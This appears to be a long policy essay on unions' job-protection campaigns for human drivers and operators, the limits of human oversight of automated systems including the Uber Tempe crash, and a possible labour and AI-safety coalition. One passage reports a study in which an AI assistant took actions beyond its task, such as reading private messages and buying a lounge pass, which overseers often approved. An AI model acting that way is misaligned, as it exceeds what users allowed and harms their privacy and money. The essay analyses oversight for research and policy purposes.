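Job protection was decisive or contributed in 15 of the 22 cases. In nine of those, sponsors, officials or the text of the law openly named jobs or income. In five, the defenders gave only a public-interest reason such as safety, and in New York State the governor's office gave none. The evidence that defenders hid a job-protection motive is strong only for New Jersey's petrol dealers. The pilots and the railway unions also argued mainly from safety, but many of them probably believed that argument.

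Unions have been just as open about protecting jobs in the campaigns over state bills. In The Trucker's *Teamsters call on Texas lawmakers to require human drivers in autonomous vehicles*, Brent Taylor, a Texas leader of the union, accuses "out-of-state billionaires" of trying to steal drivers' jobs. Autobody News' *Kentucky Vetoes Driverless Vehicle Bill Amid Safety Concerns* reports that a Teamsters leader called a bill to allow driverless vehicles "a threat to middle-class jobs and public safety". The union's statements in New York and Nevada also give both reasons. Washington Examiner's *Embracing the future*, an opinion piece, nonetheless argues that supporters present driver requirements as safety measures when their deeper purpose is to protect jobs.

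Job protection is less visible in the bills themselves, so anyone who read only the legislation would overestimate how much of the campaign was about safety. The Massachusetts bill that unions backed is called "An Act Relative to the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles", although Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025) describes it as addressing workforce concerns too. The official summary of Colorado's 2026 act describes the driver's task as preventing illegal or unsafe driving and does not mention employment.

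Unmentioned interests belong more often to businesses and professions than to unions. The New Jersey dealers are one example, and Iowa may offer another. *Autonomous cars in Iowa would need human drivers under proposed bills* (Hanson, 2026) reports that trial lawyers joined unions in February 2026 in supporting two bills that they said would protect Iowans from the new technology. One of the bills would make the owner of a self-driving vehicle liable for its crashes, giving injury lawyers a clear defendant to sue.

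## Whether a required human makes systems safer

The reasons legislators or unions wanted a person beside a machine do not show what that person does for safety. A person provides real oversight only if they can see what matters, have time to act on it, have the authority to stop the system, and are not punished for using that authority, even if the alarm proves false. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a cross-disciplinary research seminar, similarly makes effective oversight depend on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. It gives less attention to time and freedom from punishment, which matter a great deal at work, where a supervisor has a schedule to keep and an employer who pays for every stop.

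European law has the same gap. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't specify how long they should have to decide, or protect an overseer whose employer thinks they stop the system too often. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can confirm that training took place and that a stop button exists, which costs little. Or researchers can let overseers work with the system for a set period and count the errors they catch, which costs much more but measures what the law is meant to achieve. Most of the human-presence requirements that unions have sought don't go even as far as the first check, because they require a person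 without specifying how well the person must do.

### How attention fades

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) used a simple flight simulator to study automation complacency, a supervisor's fading attention to a reliable machine. Their 24 participants steered a target and managed fuel by hand while a computer watched four gauges and corrected faults, which occurred 16 times every ten minutes. For half the participants, the computer caught the same number of faults throughout, either 14 of the 16 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels. All the participants knew that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

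Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 that people working with a computer whose performance varied were soon catching more than 80 percent of its misses. People whose computer performed steadily caught far fewer, with no significant difference between steadily good and steadily mediocre performance. The gap between the groups became substantial after about 20 minutes. When the computer stopped working altogether near the end, people who had used the steady version improved but still did not catch up.

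When watching the gauges was their only task, people did it well regardless of how the computer behaved. Complacency in the simulator therefore came partly from having other things to do, which supports giving a supervisor one machine and no second job. But people in the simulator had at least two faults to catch every ten minutes, and a session lasted half an hour. Supervising a truck that drives for weeks between serious failures is a much longer and duller task.

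### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the trip from camera footage and software logs.

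The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then delayed hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. The audible alert came about 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The operator looked up about a second before the collision and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

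On paper, the operator's job met all four conditions. The view was clear, and the investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, which was short but enough. The operator could brake or steer at any moment, and nothing in the investigation suggests that Uber punished people for taking over. These conditions make oversight possible, but they don't ensure that the operator pays attention. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called the distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of continuous driving.

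Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system had warned that it was disengaging, and the same operator took control three seconds later. People seem to respond much better to a failure when an alarm alerts them than when they have to notice it themselves. An earlier alarm might have saved Herzberg, and so might Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its own software was driving, partly because the two radar systems interfered with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the accident with its system on, the car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but in a British laboratory's track test, the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed sharply.

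The crash also provides some of the best evidence for a larger crew. Until about five months earlier, a second employee had sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events, but Uber gave that task to the driver so that it could run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection, since a second person might have spotted the danger and would have reminded the first of their duties. Uber brought the second person back after the crash. Managers had also seldom checked the cameras that faced the operators, though the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule.

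### Who takes the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, supervision and handling of complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years' probation.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and work, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Drawing on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. An operator who watches television at the wheel deserves some of the blame, but the person whom prosecutors charged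 had not chosen the braking design, the staffing or the supervision. When a union wins a human-presence requirement, its members get this legal exposure along with the jobs, so liability is as much a matter for bargaining as pay.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. Green argued that the policies also cause harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. Green would instead require agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose.

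Green was writing about governments that want to use an algorithm and add a person to make it acceptable. Unions usually face a company that would willingly do without the person. Yet requiring a person to be present can also make an unproven machine acceptable, as A.B. 316 would have done for heavy trucks in California and the state's 2026 permits now do. If the operators on board watch no better than the one in Tempe, the public has less protection than legislators think. This argument is weaker where the machine would be running anyway, since even a poor supervisor catches some errors.

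### Do supervisors catch AI's mistakes?

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an AI coding agent that sometimes made a hidden mistake, such as a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. They fixed 28 of these 71 mistakes. In 79 percent of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Most did check the agent's work, but many only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to review its own work. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no difference. A licence that tests knowledge of the work may therefore improve oversight more than a course in using the tool.

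Their attention also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true drop could be much smaller.

Having a person approve every step doesn't guarantee safety either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 who had to approve or reject each of 18 actions still allowed 40 percent of those that went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The figure is 32 percent without one of those actions, a harmless call to confirm a flight. They spent about eight seconds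 on each action and reported a high degree of control. No real money or data was at stake, which may have made them careless.

Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some of them received ChatGPT advice into which the researchers had inserted errors, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the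 figures were 80 and 20 percent. The experiment was a severe test, because the radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to build trust, and then 40 cases in which 12 suggestions were wrong.

Specialists in two 2026 pathology studies resisted bad advice much better. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, adopting wrong advice caused harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 percent. That rate is low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times, and harm followed about one in ten of its mistakes. This is still a good result, and it suggests that experts doing familiar work, with the evidence in front of them, can act as a real check.

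According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from artificial exercises. These percentages should therefore not be applied to a truck cab or a crane. Practice with feedback looks promising. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28 percent of hidden mistakes in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier work turned out.

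A required human may become a less effective safeguard over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who stop doing a task gradually lose the skill they need to judge it. The evidence on AI is still early, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their skill at the work. Unions have long bargained over shifts, breaks and training, so they are well placed to win such terms.

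### What organised workers add

The argument that unions improve safety is mainly that their members report problems and can call in outside help. The best-known study is Alison Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), which compared unionised and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, allowing for differences such as size. Unionised mines had about a sixth to a third fewer traumatic injuries and between a quarter and two-thirds fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare.

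Morantz relied on traumatic injuries and deaths because they are hard to hide. Unionised mines reported more minor injuries, probably because their miners were more willing to report them, although these mines may in fact have had more. The study was observational, so safer mines may have been more likely to keep a union for other reasons. Earlier research on the 1970s and 1980s had found no such benefit.

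Newer work addresses some of these doubts. Aaron Sojourner and Jooyoung Yang compared workplaces where a union narrowly won a recognition vote with those where it narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Union wins led to more government safety inspections, more inspections with a workers' representative present, and more penalties. This is good evidence that unions increase enforcement, though it doesn't show how many injuries the enforcement prevents. Adam Dean and colleagues (2022) found that American nursing homes with unions had about 11 percent lower Covid-19 death rates among residents, which matters here because the people protected were not union members.

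Miners and nursing-home staff did physical work among the hazards they reported and could see when something was wrong. A remote operator with a video feed knows much less. These studies support giving workers a protected way to raise the alarm, but they don't show that adding a person beside a machine makes it safer.

### How a job motive bends oversight

A union that wants to save jobs may protect the wrong post for safety. Uber's Tempe centre employed 254 vehicle operators, while its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. A union bargaining for the operators would have had little reason to demand one. The maintenance jobs that New Jersey's dockworkers reportedly gained with semi-automated cranes are another example.

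Bargaining over jobs can also spread workers' attention too thinly. A union may settle for someone who is nominally in charge of many machines, and an employer who has to pay for a person will look for other work for them to do. The flight-simulator experiments suggest that these extra duties are what impairs attention. Adding people so that each supervises fewer machines does not fully solve the problem either, since supervisors in Bogg and Birrell's study did worse with three vehicles than with five.

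The third distortion is a rule that does not depend on performance data. When no result could change a rule, people have little reason to measure how well the machine performs or how often the required person catches its mistakes. New Jersey required attendants at gas pumps for decades without figures comparing them with customers who pump their own gas.

Safety arguments lose credibility when they always support keeping the same jobs. The sponsors of Colorado's 2026 truck bill rejected an offer that would have kept drivers for hazardous loads and school buses. A legislator who later hears the same groups warn about a driverless tanker has some reason to discount the warning, even if it is correct.

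The motive to protect jobs can also improve oversight. Passing safety rules takes money and votes, and people inconvenienced by stalled robotaxis rarely organise. A union sponsored S.B. 1246, which reached the governor, and the bill kept its duties on outages and response times after the staffing ratio was removed.

Workers also have inside knowledge. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from marked crossings. Uber trained them for this, but its software did not account for it. An organised workforce might have pressed the company to fix the software, though workers might not have connected what they saw on the road with the gap in its design.

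The condition that laws most often leave out is protection for supervisors who object, which a union can provide. Every false alarm costs the employer money, so a supervisor who can be dismissed at will has a reason not to object in doubtful cases. A grievance procedure lets a supervisor make the employer justify any discipline.

Delay can also help by letting evidence build up, as it did while companies tested heavy trucks outside California. But a driver requirement in every state would rule out the kind of comparison the 1981 cockpit task force relied on.

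### A checklist for a proposed rule

These questions can be put to any proposed autonomy limit, whoever is sponsoring it.

1. Which harm is the person supposed to prevent?
2. Can the person see it coming?
3. Is there time to act, allowing for a lapse of attention?
4. Can the person stop the system, and does stopping make everyone safe?
5. What protects a person who stops it unnecessarily?
6. What else must the person do at the same time?
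7. Has anyone tested how often people in this post catch failures?
8. What result would loosen, tighten or end the rule?

The table applies them to A.B. 316, California's 2023 truck bill, and to the clause in the East and Gulf Coast dockworkers' contract that requires one operator for each new yard crane while a terminal is working ships and trucks at the same time.

| Question | A.B. 316 | Crane clause |
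|---|---|---|
| Harm | Collisions on public roads | Striking a person or truck while placing a container |
| View | Direct, from the cab | By video, which fog or rain can block |
| Time | Seconds, after hours of watching | Better, because the operator makes the final move |
| Power to stop | Yes, though a sudden stop on a motorway has its own risks | Yes, with control of vertical and horizontal movement |
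| Protection | Depends on the employer or a union contract | Union contract |
| Other duties | One truck | One crane in busy periods, no minimum otherwise |
| Tests of the person | None required | None published |
| What could change it | A report to legislators, with no safety threshold | Expiry in 2030, with no safety threshold |

The crane clause provides better oversight than the truck bill, although the union openly sought the clause to save jobs and the truck bill's supporters talked far more about safety. The crane operator carries out the dangerous part of the lift, and doing that work keeps their attention on it. The truck bill requires a person to watch a machine that hardly ever fails, which is the task the operator in Tempe failed at. The bill would have been a stronger safety measure if it had also required early alarms, cameras that check the operator's attention, and a public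 record of every operator takeover.

The contract could also provide the missing evidence on crew size, because the old and new staffing arrangements will both operate in the same ports for several years. If employers and the union published incidents per thousand lifts under each arrangement, adjusted for the age of the machines, they would have the first real comparison of crane crew sizes.

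## Workers and safety advocates as a coalition for slowing AI

The unions behind driver bills and crane contracts want to limit particular machines in particular workplaces. Other campaigners want to slow AI as a whole, including the training of stronger models, because they fear that developers will lose control of it. These campaigners have the support of well-known scientists but few members, while unions have millions of members, money and long experience in stopping bills. The two groups have already worked together in Washington, though mainly to defend the power of US states to regulate AI.

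### What each group wants

The most far-reaching demand comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

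Union demands mostly concern how employers use AI. Bomey (2026) reported in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, wants states to stop AI from surveilling workers or making health care decisions without human oversight. The Teamsters want a "safety operator" in every robotaxi and driverless truck. The Economic Policy Institute, the think tank that published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, is working with the AFL-CIO's technology institute on a federal programme that covers bargaining rights and unemployment insurance.

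Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, comes closest to voicing the fear of losing control of AI. She said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. Her union also runs a training programme with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Professional bodies such as the American Medical Association want a licensed person to be accountable for decisions about patients. Child-safety groups object to how chatbots affect young users. Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, said in 2025 that AI companions pose "unacceptable risks" to anyone under 18. Opponents of AI data centres mostly want to keep them out of their own towns.

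| Group | Main demand | What could satisfy it while AI training continues |
|---|---|---|
| Teamsters | A person in every driverless vehicle | That person, or guaranteed jobs |
| AFL-CIO | Limits on employers' use of AI | Workplace laws and bargaining rights |
| Building trades unions | More data centres, built by members | Construction contracts |
| Professional bodies | A licensed person in charge | Licensing rules |
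| Child-safety groups | Protection for minors | Age limits and liability |
| Data-centre opponents | No local site, or lower bills | Another site, or cheaper power |
| Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence until it is safe | Proof of safety and public consent |

### The fights over state AI laws

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill threatened all these groups at once, except the building trades. That month the signatories of a letter published by the National Consumer Law Center (2025) listed their concerns together, from rent-setting software and civil rights to cyber attacks and biological weapons. They added that attorneys general from all 50 states had warned Congress about AI's use in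 child sexual abuse.

The AFL-CIO (2025) and its member unions sent the Senate their own letter in June, citing worker surveillance, "algorithmic firing" and deepfakes and calling the states "our last line of defense". Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then offered to shorten the proposed ban on state AI laws to five years. The federation told senators in its *Letter Supporting Amendment That Would Strike State-Level AI Regulation Ban* that the change was not an overall improvement.

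Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Cruz, who had championed the ban, also voted to remove it, so not all 99 senators had objected from the start. Unions and safety groups can't claim sole credit for the result, because Republican governors had also lobbied to keep their states' powers.

Supporters of pre-emption tried again in November, this time through the annual defence bill. The AFL-CIO (2025), writing on behalf of nearly 15 million workers, called it outrageous to revive the idea so soon after the Senate vote. Attorneys general from 36 states and territories opposed it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Unions sent congressional leaders another joint letter, which was posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an AI policy group outside the labour movement. Congress left pre-emption out of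 the bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order could not repeal any state law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

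In a letter to Congress, the free-market group Americans for Prosperity (2026) and its allies argued that temporary pre-emption would help start-ups compete and give Congress time to write a national framework, while existing laws continued to apply. The argument depends on Congress using that time. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only step Congress could plausibly take on AI before the elections was a fairly weak measure on electricity costs.

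A narrower proposal put more strain on the coalition. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years. Its backers presented it mainly as a way to replace California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency for frontier AI, the most capable models. Safety campaigners care most about those laws, while unions care more about rules on employers. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

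A letter published by the campaign group Demand Progress (2026) gave the other partners a reason to stay in the coalition. Its signatories predicted that AI companies would claim that nearly any state AI law regulates "development", and that states would give up rather than pay for years of litigation. "Preemption does not have to win in court to win", they wrote. Colorado's experience partly supports this prediction. After the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over its 2024 AI Act, the state replaced the act with a weaker law before any court had ruled. But Governor Polis had doubted the act since signing it, so the suits may only have hastened the change.

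The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, makes the division clearer. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. Under this wording, Illinois could keep its ban on AI therapy, and a driver requirement would probably survive, although a separate transport bill could override it. Unions and child-safety groups would therefore lose little, but safety campaigners would have to decide whether the bill's federal audits and assessments of catastrophic risk were worth giving up stronger state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes these federal provisions.

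On 19 November, Trahan proposed avoiding that choice through "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stand. The proposal's prospects have improved since the elections because Democrats will control both chambers from January, as Smith (2026) noted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Floor preemption would suit every coalition partner, but it would also remove the threat that brought them together.

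Their one notable joint action on another subject came in May 2026. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the institute and three partners led 40 organisations in a letter about discrimination and workers' rights, which the Future of Life Institute signed later. The Future of Life Institute is concerned with catastrophe, but the rules it was supporting cover how employers use AI and do not limit the training of stronger models.

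### Data centres on the ballot

Local residents have probably obstructed the AI industry's expansion more than unions or safety groups have. On 3 November 2026, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centres. According to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 favouring them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

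Residents started more than half of these measures, and 77 percent of voters rejected development (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). All ten Ohio communities that the grassroots group Conserve Ohio had supported changed their charters to restrict large data centres (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Monterey Park, California, had approved the country's first permanent ban in June with more than 86 percent of the vote (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

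It is unclear how much these votes slow AI. The Week's *The data center backlash* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Yet *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reported that spending on data-centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the value of a project can include computers as well as buildings, and construction spending lags behind decisions. But a developer turned away by one town can try another, so a local ban may move a data centre without reducing the total.

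Voters seem to have acted mainly on local grievances. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, said people on the doorstep almost always raised utility bills and data centres. Matthew Rodriguez, a Texas organiser, said rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said people in focus groups described the buildings as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angrier about losing control of their lives than about any one use of AI.

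Polls differ on how much AI and data centres mattered on election day. Buchanan said AI came last among the issues that drove votes, at 1 percent. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported exit polls in which over half of voters said data centres were a major factor. Both can be right if Buchanan's firm asked for a single main reason, as its result suggests. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates.

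Data-centre opponents are also fighting pre-emption. Fortune (2026) reported that West Virginia reduced local zoning powers over data centres in 2025, and that developers have sued a township in Michigan and a county in North Carolina to overturn zoning decisions. Opponents therefore share an interest with unions and safety groups in stopping higher levels of government from overruling lower ones, but this doesn't give them a shared view of AI. Many would have less reason to object to a data centre if the company paid for its own power and water, even if it used the site to train the most powerful model yet.

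### Which fear moves the public

More Americans worry about job losses from AI than about extinction, though many worry about both. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 percent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. That summer, YouGov found that 43 percent were concerned that AI might end the human race. The two firms worded their questions differently, so the exact gap means little. It is still remarkable that four in ten people fear extinction, but neither poll measured how much people would give up to reduce the risk.

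More people agree when the question is general. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That wording covers a leaked password as well as a catastrophe, so the result shows wide support for caution but not which danger people had in mind. More recent polls suggest that the public is hostile to AI. The Voice of San Francisco cites a Gallup finding that 71 percent oppose an AI data centre in their community, and a University of Pennsylvania finding that only 17 percent expect AI to be good for the country.

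Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. This suggests that a union and a safety group can campaign together without weakening each other's message.

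Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* is less encouraging. In three experiments, Zhang told American workers how automation threatens jobs. They came to believe in the threat, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. Zhang ran the experiments before ChatGPT existed and did not ask about slowing the technology itself, which may be a more natural response to such news. Still, the experiments suggest that frightening people about their jobs may not make them support any particular policy. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether a more worried person votes differently.

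### Why groups block a technology

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that a group is likely to block a new technology when it has political power and expects the technology to take that power away. The prospect of losing money is not enough, because a group with secure power can let the technology in and claim a share of the gains, while a group without power cannot stop it. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), they used this idea to explain why rulers in Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industrialisation while those in Britain and Germany did not.

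The same reasoning shows when a union will accept compensation. Suppose that automating a job saves an employer $100,000 a year for ten years and costs the worker $60,000 a year. A payment of $80,000 a year would leave both better off. But if the union expects to lose its power to strike after two years, it can count on only $160,000 of the promised $800,000, against a loss of $600,000. It should refuse unless the employer pays in advance or guarantees the jobs that keep the union strong. The East Coast dockworkers had already won a large raise but still held out for operators on new cranes.

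The alliance can easily lose a partner that trusts an offer of compensation or a new job. Indian bank clerks, for example, accepted computers once growing banks could credibly promise them other work. Compensation cannot settle the objection of campaigners who fear losing control of AI, because nobody could enforce the promise if AI took power from people in general. Strong evidence of safety might settle it, but would do little for a driver about to lose their job. The alliance could therefore lose workers if job guarantees came first, or safety campaigners if safety evidence came first.

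Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is about ruling elites, so it fits American unions imperfectly. Unions represent only about a tenth of American workers. They can block a machine where a contract or a close vote gives them a veto, but they couldn't keep AI out of the whole economy.

### Partners who gain from AI

The building trades have already sided with AI companies over data centres. Their federation of 14 unions agreed a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and a labour agreement in April for a large data centre in Michigan. Without data centres, private non-residential construction spending in June would have been nearly 8 percent lower than a year earlier. One electricians' branch in northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. Electricians and plumbers have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data centres, Bomey reported.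 At packed council meetings, union members often answer residents' complaints when executives don't, according to Levy of the Associated Press.

Members of these unions are paid for each week of construction, so the unions don't have to trust a promise about the distant future. An electrician with steady work for the first time in years has as strong a claim to a livelihood as a truck driver, so the unions aren't simply selling out other workers. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labour studies at a Cornell University centre, told Bomey, "One loses, the other might gain."

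The teachers' union shows a milder version of the problem. Mills Rodrigo reported that Weingarten appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for a national moratorium on data-centre construction, but later said the union did not support such a moratorium. Union members may also sometimes disagree with their leaders. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes rank-and-file pushback against leaders who embrace AI.

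Workers' savings also complicate the coalition, because more working-class Americans than ever own shares. Smith and colleagues noted that investors sold about $2.5 trillion of technology stock in the days after the midterm elections. A coalition that slowed AI sharply would probably cause further falls in share prices, and some of its members would lose part of their retirement savings.

### Where labour's power runs out

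Training a stronger model requires computers, electricity, data and a few thousand specialists, very few of whom belong to a union. A contract that requires a crane operator, or a law that requires a driver, reduces what companies can earn by selling AI to ports and hauliers. This may slightly weaken the incentive to invest in AI, but it does not restrict training.

The gap matters most for AI that speeds up AI research. Safety campaigners worry about this more than about robotaxis, because models that improve their successors could leave less time to notice and fix mistakes. In AI laboratories, such systems first take over coding and experiments from well-paid engineers, many of whom welcome the help. Workers may have no mass layoffs to protest or contracts to renegotiate until the systems are far more capable.

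The building trades are the unions with direct leverage over AI training, because their members wire the data centres. A strike at a few large sites could delay a new model more than any law on driverless trucks. But these unions want the sites built. Persuading them to support a slowdown would probably require other work of similar value, such as power lines or housing, paid for by governments or AI companies.

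### The case for the alliance

Tyler Turner, president of a union for office and professional employees, argues that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. Mills Rodrigo argues that a divided labour movement is missing the chance to turn public anger about data centres into a broader campaign. Unions could offer such a campaign resources that safety groups lack, including offices in every state, members who vote, and experience writing enforceable rules.

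Delay may also be useful whatever its motive. If researchers need more time to learn how to control advanced AI, a month gained through an electricity dispute helps as much as a month gained through a safety law. In principle, a union could also protect engineers at AI laboratories who raise the alarm, as it protects other workers who do so. Some advocates already connect jobs and safety. In a post-election discussion, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said that government was doing too little to prepare for changes to employment and called for a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before release.

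The argument from delay is weaker than it sounds, because the benefit depends partly on what companies do with the time. A rule that keeps robotaxis out of Boston doesn't slow a laboratory in San Francisco, and a data-centre ban that sends a project abroad may put it out of reach of American inspectors. Delay helps most when it slows the dangerous activity itself and somebody uses the time to do the missing research.

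### The case against it

Industry's main charge is that safety is a cover for self-interest. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen used Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to attack calls for AI regulation. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe in AI risk, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out competitors. Andreessen also has a financial interest in the debate, and his firm has since helped fund Leading the Future, a political network that spent millions on the 2026 elections.

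Companies that build driverless vehicles make a similar charge against unions. Chris Urmson, chief executive of Aurora, told Axios that trucking is "a very dangerous job" and that the Teamsters' effort is misguided. If driverless vehicles become safer than human drivers, keeping the drivers would lead to more deaths. Safety groups that back the Teamsters would then be defending a rule that kills people, which would damage their credibility on every other issue.

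Peter Finn of the Teamsters replied that the purpose of robotaxis is "to get rid of the driver" at the public's expense, and that people are entitled to decide how a technology is used. He makes this political argument openly, so the charge of concealment doesn't fit it well. But he doesn't answer Urmson's point about deaths, which only someone with good crash data could do. Safety campaigners can answer the charge of concealment more easily, since a law requiring audits of AI laboratories would protect none of the jobs that unions are defending. Critics who suspect a hidden interest behind such a law have to look to the companies, as Andreessen did.

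Some critics on the left distrust the alliance for the opposite reason. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the largest models in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that its talk of powerful future minds distracted from present harms, including the exploitation of workers. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment suggests that the public can keep both in mind. But legislators have time and votes for only a few bills each session, so a coalition that could pass just one would have to choose between a bill on automated firing and a bill on frontier models.

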